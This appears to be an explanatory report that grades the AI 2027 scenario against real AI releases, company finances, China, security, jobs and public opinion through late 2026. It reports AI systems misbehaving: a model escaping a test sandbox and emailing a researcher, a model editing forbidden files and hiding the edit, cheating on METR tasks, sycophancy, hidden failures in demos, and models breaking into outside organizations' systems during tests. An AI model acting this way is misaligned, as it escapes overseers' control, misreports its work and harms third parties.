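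Losses matter if a company attracts customers by charging less than its product costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, or 3% of revenue, after a profit in the second. That loss is too small for subsidies to explain its sales. OpenAI's operating loss was about $14 billion on revenue of $10 billion, though the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable. Operating losses include research on future models, so OpenAI's loss doesn't prove that it sells its services below cost. AI 2027 also expected the leading company to spend heavily. In Dean's forecast, computing alone costs more than the company's revenue in 2025 and almost 90% of its revenue in 2026.

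Anthropic's spending commitments are a bigger risk to future growth. Its November filing listed about $895 billion in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If sales growth slows, the company will have trouble paying for the computing power that the scenario requires.

The strongest reason for caution is that spending on AI can grow much faster than its benefits. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months, while their main estimate is that AI raised output by only about half. The company evidently thought the tools were worth paying for. Revenue is therefore good evidence that AI does valuable work and that companies can pay for more research, but weak evidence of how close AI is to doing that research alone.

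High revenue could even slow research, since customers and researchers need the same chips. FutureSearch expected superhuman coders later than the other forecasters, partly because it thought commercial success might matter more to AI companies than the race to AGI. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a year after the scenario came out, FutureSearch still considered such commercial distractions real but was less sure how much they would delay progress.

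## Real model releases compared with Agent-0 and Agent-1

The closest real counterpart of Agent-0 is GPT-5, from August 2025, and that of Agent-1 is Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol resembles the cheap Agent-1-mini. Claude Mythos Preview is harder to match because in April 2026 it already had much of the hacking ability that AI 2027 gives Agent-2 in January 2027, but it was much worse at research than Agent-2. The race between American companies was closer than AI 2027 predicted. AI 2027 was also too optimistic about how the models would behave.

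### What AI 2027 says about each model

AI 2027 says little about Agent-0 beyond its size and the rivals that catch up with it in early 2026. It gives no benchmark scores for Agent-0 itself and describes no particular strengths or weaknesses.

AI 2027 describes Agent-1 in the most detail and likens it to a scatterbrained employee. The model knows more facts than any human and is quick at well-defined coding, but it fails at unfamiliar video games. A footnote gives three reasons why it is so good at AI research: OpenBrain trains it for that purpose, the company's own code makes good training material, and computers can check code automatically. Its training in coding and web browsing also makes it good at hacking.

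In AI 2027, Agent-1-mini costs a tenth as much as Agent-1, is easier to adapt to particular uses, and "blows the competition out of the water".

In AI 2027's scenario for January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but only about as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at choosing what to study. OpenBrain trains it on new data every day. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped and wanted to survive, it might be able to copy itself to other computers and avoid detection. OpenBrain doesn't release it, and officially only 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials know what it can do.

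### The main releases

The scores in the table are from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's list covers models up to December 2025.

| Date | Model | Company | Score or note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 137.2 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 146.8 |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 143.1 |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
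| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 154.0 |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 149.9 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 152.0 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Public |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | Public |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Public |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Selected organizations only |
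| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Public |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Fable public, Mythos restricted |
| By July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Open-weight |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Fable public, Mythos restricted |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Selected organizations first |
| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | Cheaper model |
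| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Fable public, Mythos restricted |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI | Strongest model and cheaper model |

Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5 about every seven weeks. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected frequent releases and left most of them out of the story for brevity. Each fictional model stands for several months of real releases, so any match is approximate.

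### Agent-0 and its rivals

GPT-5 fits Agent-0 best because it was the leading company's newest public model when "late 2025" began in September, and because rivals soon caught up with it, as they do with Agent-0 in the scenario. Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 equaled it six days later, both slightly earlier than the scenario's date of early 2026. The main weakness of the match is that GPT-5's training run was probably smaller than Agent-0's.

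Open-weight models took longer. The best one on Epoch AI's list for 2025, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, scored 145.3, almost five points below GPT-5. The top score among all models rose about one point a month that year. At that rate, open-weight models would have reached GPT-5's level in spring 2026, around the predicted date. They had certainly reached it by July, when the open-weight Kimi K3 ranked fourth among all models on another index, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

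### Two candidates for Agent-1 on the same day

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day. Both dates fit the scenario's timing for Agent-1. GPT-5.3-Codex could be compared to Agent-1 for its role in research, because OpenAI described it as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The evidence of skill is better for Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 97% of its runs on RE-Bench, the test of AI research engineering, and had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks.

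Neither model fits every part of Agent-1's profile. AI 2027 gave Agent-1 a score of 80% on OSWorld, but the best reported score in March was GPT-5.4's 75%. Estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in spring range from well below Agent-1's multiplier of 1.5 to well above it, and they cover both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

The period of secret use was also shorter than in AI 2027, where OpenBrain has Agent-1 to itself for several months. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading noted that Opus 4.6 came only ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and guessed that the public was getting the best coding agents about a month after the companies' own staff. The delay was longer for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but did not offer to the public. Ordinary customers got a comparable model, Fable 5, nine weeks later.

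| Fictional model | Closest by date | Closest by skills | Closest by role in research | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | GPT-5 | Unclear, since it has no scores | No role described | GPT-5 |
| Agent-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Agent-1-mini | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | No role described | GPT-6.2 Sol |
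| Agent-2 | Not due yet | Mythos Preview, for hacking only | Anthropic's unreleased models of autumn 2026 | None yet |

### A cheap model in late 2026

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model only eleven weeks older, at roughly 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol's price per token is a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's launch price, and more economical use of tokens probably accounts for most of the remaining difference. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) put its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, one point below GPT-6 Astra, at $0.72 per task instead of $3.26.

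A sevenfold price difference is smaller than the tenfold one in AI 2027, but the scenario compares Agent-1-mini with a model from early 2026, not with one from September. A footnote in the scenario says that the price of a given level of ability falls about 50-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold drop would take only seven months, and the performance of a February model would cost about a twentieth as much by mid-November. The existing trend was therefore enough to predict a much cheaper model.

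The prediction about the competition was less accurate. OpenAI improved its position but did not leave its rivals far behind. Its models offered the best value at most levels of ability, but Anthropic's and Meta's still did at some, and Claude Fable 5.2 was the strongest model overall.

### Was Mythos Preview an early Agent-2?

The case for calling Mythos Preview an early Agent-2 is based on hacking and secrecy. FutureSearch made the comparison in April 2026, the week Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that was 27 years old. Anthropic's security testers said these abilities had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. AI 2027 had given the same explanation for hacking ability, but in Agent-1 rather than Agent-2.

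Some security researchers were less impressed. One noted that almost every successful attack in one of Anthropic's tests relied on the same two flaws, and in another test, small open-weight models also spotted one of the best-known flaws. But Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser after using Mythos Preview to search for them, so the model was clearly useful to professionals, even if fewer of its discoveries were dangerous than the headline number suggests.

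In another test, researchers told Mythos Preview to try to break out of a restricted environment. It got out, reached the internet and emailed one of the researchers. In a separate test, it edited files it was not supposed to change and hid the edit without being told to. The ability feared in Agent-2 goes much further, because it includes taking over other computers and surviving there unnoticed. FutureSearch agreed that Mythos Preview had not reached that level.

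Anthropic's restrictions also differed from OpenBrain's, and look more like a delayed release than the start of a secret project. OpenBrain tells almost nobody about Agent-2 and mainly wants to use it for research. Anthropic published a long evaluation of Mythos Preview and gave about 40 organizations access so that they could fix their software. In June it released Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 but with extra safeguards.

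One of Fable 5's restrictions was closer to the scenario. At first, Anthropic made the model give worse help with machine learning research without telling users. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers were furious and that Anthropic quickly changed the rule. Fable 5 now refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, with a notice to the user. In AI 2027, OpenBrain also cites the danger of AI that can do AI research as a reason for keeping information from the public, but Anthropic's customers at least know that a restriction exists.

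Mythos Preview's research ability is the strongest evidence against calling it an Agent-2. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, whereas credible estimates of the multiplier at Anthropic in spring 2026 were between about 1.3 and 1.7. Mythos Preview's hacking ability therefore arrived about nine months early, while its research ability was roughly on schedule. AI 2027 assumed that the two abilities would rise together. Hacking may have improved faster because a program can check immediately whether an attack works, while a research idea can take weeks to test.

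OpenAI reached a similar level of hacking ability five months later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The head of Anthropic's security testing team had estimated in April that competitors would need six to eighteen months to catch up, so OpenAI got there slightly sooner than predicted.

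### Claude finishes Pokémon

AI 2027 gave video games as its example of what Agent-1 could not do. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to beat Pokémon Red. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that the run took about 112,000 steps over multiple months. In June, Fable beat Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, not far from what a typical ten-year-old would need.

Fable may even have learned the game more efficiently than a child. Planned Obsolescence compares the computation each used, with rough figures of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a child's brain and 4×10¹¹ per token for a leading model. In 50 hours, the child's brain performs 1.8×10²⁰ operations. Fable could process 450 million tokens with the same number. This comparison leaves out the computation used to train the model and everything the child had learned beforehand.

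Pokémon is also a poor example of an unfamiliar game, because Claude had probably read many guides to it during training, and FireRed is a remake of Red. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games that come without instructions, is a better test of learning from scratch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99% on it. Those games are short, however, so the score is little evidence that the model can keep track of a plan for days.

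AI still loses at harder games. Slay the Spire is a card game whose difficulty players can raise one level at a time. In one project, agents using software built specially for the game won six of ten runs at the easiest level but none of 21 runs two levels up. A good human player would do far better after 50 hours of practice.

Planned Obsolescence also looked at everyday tasks, which are closer to what AI 2027 meant by "simple long-horizon tasks". As of August 2026, it was unclear whether an agent could organize a child's birthday party for 20 guests from start to finish, and nobody had shown an agent organizing a wedding for 100. Agents could probably do each step, but they were not reliable enough to do all of them in order. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports similar complaints in November from early testers of GPT-6.2, who said the models got stuck in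 unproductive loops and stopped before finishing tasks. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements.

AI 2027's description of Agent-1 was therefore right when Opus 4.6 came out, but its example of a weakness, video games, was out of date by summer. In the scenario, OpenBrain is training Agent-2 on "lots of video games" in January 2027, so real models overcame this weakness more than half a year before that, at least for familiar games.

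### How far ahead was the leading company?

AI 2027 expected OpenBrain's rivals to be three to nine months behind. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that the gap between the top American companies looked more like zero to two months. One reader objected that the project hadn't named the leader, and doubted there was one, since different companies were ahead in different areas.

Release dates give a rough check. The table shows how long it took a rival to match each leading model.

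| Measure | Leading model | Model that caught up | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | o3 (OpenAI) | Grok 4 (xAI) | 12 weeks |
| Epoch index | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 15 weeks |
| Coding agents | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 12 weeks |
| General ability | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | About 11 weeks |
| Hacking | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 21 weeks |

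The coding result is from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which gave GPT-6 Astra 67 points, about the same as Fable 5. The delay for general ability is an estimate. GPT-6 Astra was five points behind Fable 5.1 in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra. But Artificial Analysis must have changed the index between September and November, because GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 61 to about 57.

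Most of these delays are close to three months, the low end of AI 2027's range. They overstate the real lead because a company counts as having caught up only once it releases a model. Gemini 3 Pro scored four points higher than GPT-5 when it came out, so Google had probably passed GPT-5 internally some time before. Google's June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came within a point of o3, well inside the margin of error, two months after o3's release.

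Another method is to convert the gaps between scores into time. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was two points behind Google on the Epoch index, Anthropic was four behind and xAI was more than six behind. Scores were rising by about a point a month, so the three companies were roughly two, four and six months behind. Anthropic trailed OpenAI on this index, but on METR's coding tasks its Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer time horizon than OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from the same month.

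A lead of one to three months fits this evidence best. The AI Futures Project's figure is reasonable for the top two companies at the end of 2025, but too low for Anthropic's lead in mid-2026, especially in hacking. In September, four models from three companies (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3) were about level on coding, and Fable 5.1 was three points ahead.

### Safeguards against biological weapons

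AI 2027 expected that Agent-1 "could offer substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons" and that OpenBrain would reassure the government that the model would refuse. Real companies began to treat this risk as serious in mid-2025, when OpenAI raised its rating of its models' biological capability to "High" and Anthropic moved to ASL-3, a stricter set of safety and security rules.

Both companies first gave their models these ratings as a precaution, without proof that the models would be of much use to a terrorist. The ratings therefore show that the companies could no longer rule out the danger, which is a weaker claim than AI 2027's prediction. No public test can safely establish how much the models would help a terrorist.

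OpenBrain relies on training Agent-1 to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse, but adds separate programs that check for such requests. If one flags a request to Fable 5 about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, a weaker Claude model answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that only vetted partners, in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, can use Mythos 5.1. These measures don't depend entirely on the model behaving well, so they are stronger than OpenBrain's reassurance that Agent-1 will refuse.

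### Flattery and cheating

AI 2027 described Agent-1 as often sycophantic, meaning it tells researchers what they want to hear. Real models had the same fault. In late April 2025, weeks after AI 2027 came out, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The prediction was correct but easy to make, since researchers already knew about the problem.

AI 2027 was right about the kind of misconduct models would engage in but made it sound rarer than it was. In "a few rigged demos", the scenario's Agent-1 hides evidence of its failures to get better ratings. Real models cheated in ordinary tests as well, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks.

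### Were there no more extreme incidents?

AI 2027 also predicted that in real use there would be "no longer any incidents so extreme as in 2023–2024". Its examples were Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users and called itself Sydney, and Google's Gemini, which told a user to die. A footnote limits the claim to incidents that users did not provoke.

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project accepts that this was as extreme as the earlier incidents, but calls it only a potential counterexample because users had provoked some of the posts. xAI blamed a change to the software around the model that made Grok imitate users' extreme posts. The incident still counts at least partly against the prediction, because users hadn't provoked all of Grok's behavior, and Bing's users had also pushed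 its chatbot in odd directions.

The incidents of 2026 were more serious, because models broke into other organizations' computers. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said everything was a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had ignored signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

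Other companies had similar accidents. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the attack embarrassing for OpenAI. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

AI 2027's prediction holds only on its narrowest reading, which excludes these cases because the models were being tested and were not in normal use. That distinction matters little to an organization whose systems a model has entered. The prediction seems to assume that training would make models better behaved and that serious problems would appear only in artificial tests. Instead, models became good enough at hacking that ordinary mistakes in test setups led to real break-ins.

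### One fictional company for several real ones

OpenBrain is a good stand-in for the leading companies when they do similar things. They have released models of similar strength within weeks of each other, restricted similar abilities and had similar accidents. Which company got there first hardly matters when checking, for example, a prediction of when AI would reach a given benchmark score.

AI 2027's takeoff needs a single company with the best model, the most computing power and the best research agents, because each advantage increases the others. A company can't use a rival's unreleased model to speed up its own research. Combining the best results from each company therefore works less well as a comparison here, because the composite is ahead of any real company. OpenAI led the Epoch index for most of 2025, Google led it at the end of the year, and Anthropic had the strongest public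 model in November 2026.

One company could still gain a large lead. If AI made it progress 1.7 times as fast as its rivals, it would gain more than four months on them in half a year, putting its lead well within AI 2027's range. METR's November estimate for Anthropic suggests this is possible, but OpenAI also uses agents heavily in its research, so Anthropic's rivals will probably speed up too.

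The number of leading companies also affects the choices in the later part of the scenario. In AI 2027, the White House draws up a plan to take data centers from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. If three or more companies were within a few months of each other, officials would first have to decide which one to favor. A company that wanted to pause for safety would have to worry about being overtaken by American rivals as well as by China.

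## China, security, jobs and public attention in 2026

AI 2027's predictions about governments and the public have been less accurate than its predictions about technology. China has not begun to nationalize its AI research, and very few Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The scenario was roughly right about how far Chinese models would lag behind American ones. The Pentagon began contracting with leading AI companies more than a year earlier than predicted. Young people in jobs exposed to AI have fared worse, but how much of this is due to AI is unclear.

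| Claim | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China begins to nationalize AI research and pool its companies' work | Mid-2026 | Has not happened |
| Over 80% of China's new AI chips go to one site | Mid-2026 | Very probably wrong |
| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | Mid-2026 | Plausible, but the data are poor |
| Chinese models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About right |
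| Leading company reaches RAND's security level 3 | Mid-2026 | Probably not |
| Stock market up 30% in the year | End of 2026 | Still open |
| Turmoil in the job market for junior programmers | Late 2026 | Partly right |
| 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Pentagon contracts directly with the leading company | Late 2026 | Right, but early |
| 20% of Americans name AI as the top problem | October 2027 | Far behind |

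### China's companies kept competing

In AI 2027, China's leader has long preferred manufacturing to software, but in mid-2026 hawks in the Communist Party persuade him to take control of AI research. The process takes about a year. According to a footnote, companies at first share only ideas because they are busy finishing their own projects. By the end of 2026 they share models and divide up the work. For example, one data center might train a new model while another runs experiments.

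The AI Futures Project concluded in its August 2026 regrading that none of this seemed to have happened. Its members said they were not China experts but would probably have heard if the government had merged the country's AI projects and made acquiring chips a high priority. This is a good argument about a merger, which would affect some of China's largest listed companies, but it is weaker for secret research sharing and barely applies to the plan to steal an American model, which the same chapter describes.

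Chinese companies were still releasing rival models in the autumn. Moonshot let anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its parameters, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). The companies also share a lot of work publicly. In December, for example, DeepSeek published software that it uses to run its models on Huawei's chips. American companies can use such releases too, so this sharing gives China less of an advantage than the closed collective in AI 2027 would.

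There is also no sign of a single giant AI data center in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. If Colossus 2's chips are as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, its 946 megawatts support about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which would put Horinger at about 80,000. In the scenario, DeepCent's site has 2 million by early 2027. China could have a larger site that outsiders don't know about, but it would need about 25 times Horinger's capacity to match the scenario.

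The United States and China also began talking about AI earlier than in AI 2027, where Chinese proposals for arms control fail in the summer of 2027. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Their presidents discussed the subject in Shenzhen in November but announced few details.

### Computing power and the gap between models

Dean expected China's share of the world's AI computing power to stay at about 12% through 2027. That share would be 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, twice as many as a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million added during the year, Huawei would produce 800,000, smugglers would bring in 450,000, and companies would legally import the other 250,000.

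The world's total has grown faster than Dean expected. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply roughly 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, so China would have needed about 3.7 million for a 12% share. The predicted 3 million would have been just under 10%. In August, the AI Futures Project still considered 12% reasonable but said it didn't have a good sense of the real number. It did not grade its prediction for the largest Chinese company's computing power, because it had too little data.

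The evidence on how far Chinese models lag is better. The AI Futures Project cited an analysis that put them about four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a review of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, put DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max three to six months behind the best proprietary models.

The gap may be longer than four months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, so a four-month gap would mean that China had a comparable model in August, and the AI Futures Project thought it did not. AI 2027 also compares DeepCent with OpenBrain's best models, including unreleased ones, which can make the gap much longer. For example, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1. The two models were roughly equal, but OpenAI had probably had a model of that quality for several months.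 Adding even one or two months for unreleased models brings the estimates close to the predicted six months.

### What the security levels mean

AI 2027 takes its security levels from RAND's *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the attackers that a company can probably keep from stealing its model:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professional hackers who make only a modest effort against this particular target.
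- Level 3 stops top criminal groups and disgruntled employees.
- Level 4 stops the routine operations of the most capable states.
- Level 5 stops those states even when the theft is one of their highest priorities.

AI 2027 puts OpenBrain at security level 2 in early 2026, which it describes as typical of a fast-growing technology company with 3,000 employees, and at level 3 by mid-2026. About 5% of OpenBrain's staff work on security, but they mostly can't impose rules that would slow down research.

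In August, the AI Futures Project doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI deserved RAND's security level 3. It also thought that neither company was secure against current AI agents. RAND wrote its definitions with human attackers in mind, and it is unclear where agents belong in them. An agent working inside a company can have much of an employee's access, so if the company can't contain it, the risk is similar to that from a disgruntled employee. This concern is more than theoretical, because in the break-ins of 2026 models got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems.

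A finished model is a very large file, so a company can make it harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves its buildings. The verdict could be kinder if only that kind of theft counted, but AI 2027's account of the theft in February 2027 shows why level 3 would still not be enough against China. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves copy 4% of Agent-2, a 2.5-terabyte model, from each of 25 servers. Each server sends its piece at less than 1 gigabyte per second and finishes in under five minutes. The data center can send out about 100 gigabytes per second, so the extra traffic is not obvious.

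AI 2027's page on its tabletop exercises says it is unlikely that any AI company's security will soon be good enough to stop China. Lifland and colleagues were no more optimistic in November, when they wrote that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and might steal the model too. A recipe is much harder than a model to protect by limiting network traffic, because it fits in a few documents and some code.

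### Did the stock market rise 30%?

AI 2027 made a bold prediction that the stock market would rise 30% in 2026. Excluding dividends, the S&P 500 index of large American companies has risen at least that much in only four calendar years since 1957, most recently in 1997. The index ended 2025 at about 6,845, so it would have to finish 2026 near 8,900 to gain 30%.

Investors remained enthusiastic about AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman counted a stock market boom among the ways AI had raised American GDP. Later that month, according to Reuters, the Bank of England said share prices had recently fallen but still looked "stretched" on some measures. A late fall makes the predicted 30% rise harder to reach, but the result won't be known until markets close on 31 December.

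AI 2027 wrongly has OpenBrain among the companies leading the stock market's rise. For most of 2026, the public could not buy shares in either of OpenBrain's closest counterparts. Anthropic's shares began trading on 18 November, too late to contribute much to the market's gain that year.

### Young workers and AI

AI 2027 predicted that AI would take some jobs and create others, and that junior software engineers would suffer most because AI could do everything a computer science degree teaches.

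The best support comes from Stanford. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their 2025 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a gap of 13% by comparing young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firms, using records from ADP, a large payroll company. It also found almost 20% fewer software developers aged 22 to 25 in July 2025 than at the peak in late 2022.

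The 19% gap measures employment in the exposed group relative to the comparison group, so it doesn't mean that one in five young workers lost a job. If employment in the comparison group grew by 10%, a fall of only 11% in the exposed group would produce the same gap. Much of the change may also come from companies hiring fewer beginners rather than cutting existing staff. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

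The Banque de France found a similar pattern in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI, but total employment in those occupations had not visibly fallen. Both can be true because hiring reacts much sooner than the size of the workforce. If a company with 1,000 employees hires 40 beginners in a year instead of 50, its hiring of beginners falls by 20%, but its workforce is only 1% smaller than it would have been.

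Statistics Canada was more skeptical, finding no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a weak economy or some other common cause. Such causes may also explain part of the other studies' results. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Comparing workers at the same firm removes only some of these influences, because a firm under pressure may cut its programmers first.

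AI's effect on American jobs overall is still small. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention AI when it was the reason. Goldman estimated that data center construction had added 319,000 jobs above the trend, so the prediction that AI would also create jobs looks right, although few laid-off programmers will take those jobs. Unemployment was 4.0% in November.

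"Turmoil" therefore fairly describes the job market for junior software engineers, but the scenario probably exaggerates AI's part in it. These studies measure employment, so they don't test the claim that people who manage teams of AIs are doing very well.

Fear of losing jobs to AI has grown faster than actual job losses to AI. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

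### Protests and Pentagon contracts

The 10,000-person protest in Washington that AI 2027 predicted is unconfirmed. It is one of the scenario's less important details, since a march depends on a few organizers as much as on public opinion. Opposition to AI did become a political force in 2026, often in places where companies wanted to build data centers. According to State of AI Report's *Predictions*, opposition to data centers became a campaign issue. A poll in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) found that 72% of people opposed an AI data center in their community. Many of them may object to noise or higher electricity bills, whereas AI 2027's protesters fear unemployment.

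The prediction about defense contracts came true early. In June 2025, two months after AI 2027 came out, the Department of Defense awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, and the next month it announced agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI. AI 2027 also guessed in a footnote that the government would use an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules, and OpenAI's agreement was of this type.

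How early this prediction came true depends on its wording, which differs between two versions of AI 2027. In the copy its authors posted on a forum in April 2025, the Pentagon "quietly begins contracting OpenBrain directly" in late 2026. In the version on the website by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the Pentagon is "scaling up" such contracts at that time. The forum version's prediction came true more than a year early. The website version's is harder to grade, because $200 million was only about 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, which leaves a lot of room for growth.

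In February 2026 the Pentagon clashed publicly with Anthropic over its refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. AI 2027 predicted that bureaucracy would slow the military's use of AI, but it did not predict a dispute over which uses were allowed.

### The biggest error: public attention

In AI 2027, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027, after a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's secret model may be out of control. In its August 2026 regrading, the AI Futures Project called public attention its "biggest predictive error", because the survey it used showed no progress.

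The survey is almost certainly Gallup's, which asks people to name, in their own words, the country's most important problem. *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a prediction market based on a forecasting survey by AI Digest, explains that Gallup groups the answers and that the group relevant to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". One forecaster's note on *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, puts all technology answers together at less than 0.5%. A companion note gives 14% for immigration and 9% for inflation, so AI would have to overtake both to reach 20%.

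If attention had grown at a constant percentage rate from 0.5% in April 2025 to 20% in October 2027, it would have been about 3.6% in August 2026. If it had grown linearly, it would have been near 11%. Even 3.6% is at least seven times the level in the note. This comparison is somewhat harsh, though, because much of the increase in the story comes after the leak. Metaculus forecasters still expect a large rise, to 11.7% in January 2028, and another snapshot of the question showed an estimate of 19.3%.

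The AI Futures Project wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. Other surveys support this doubt. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 8,559 people about 39 issues. AI ranked 29th, but it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year. An issue can rise a long way from the bottom of such a list before many people put it first, so Gallup's question misses almost all of the early change.

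Opinions of AI have also become more negative. In the same research, 39% of people were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 18% were optimistic. Gallup (2026) found that, after improving for two years, Americans' views of AI had worsened during the year, especially among young adults. People who dislike AI may still be more concerned about other issues, such as the cost of rent.

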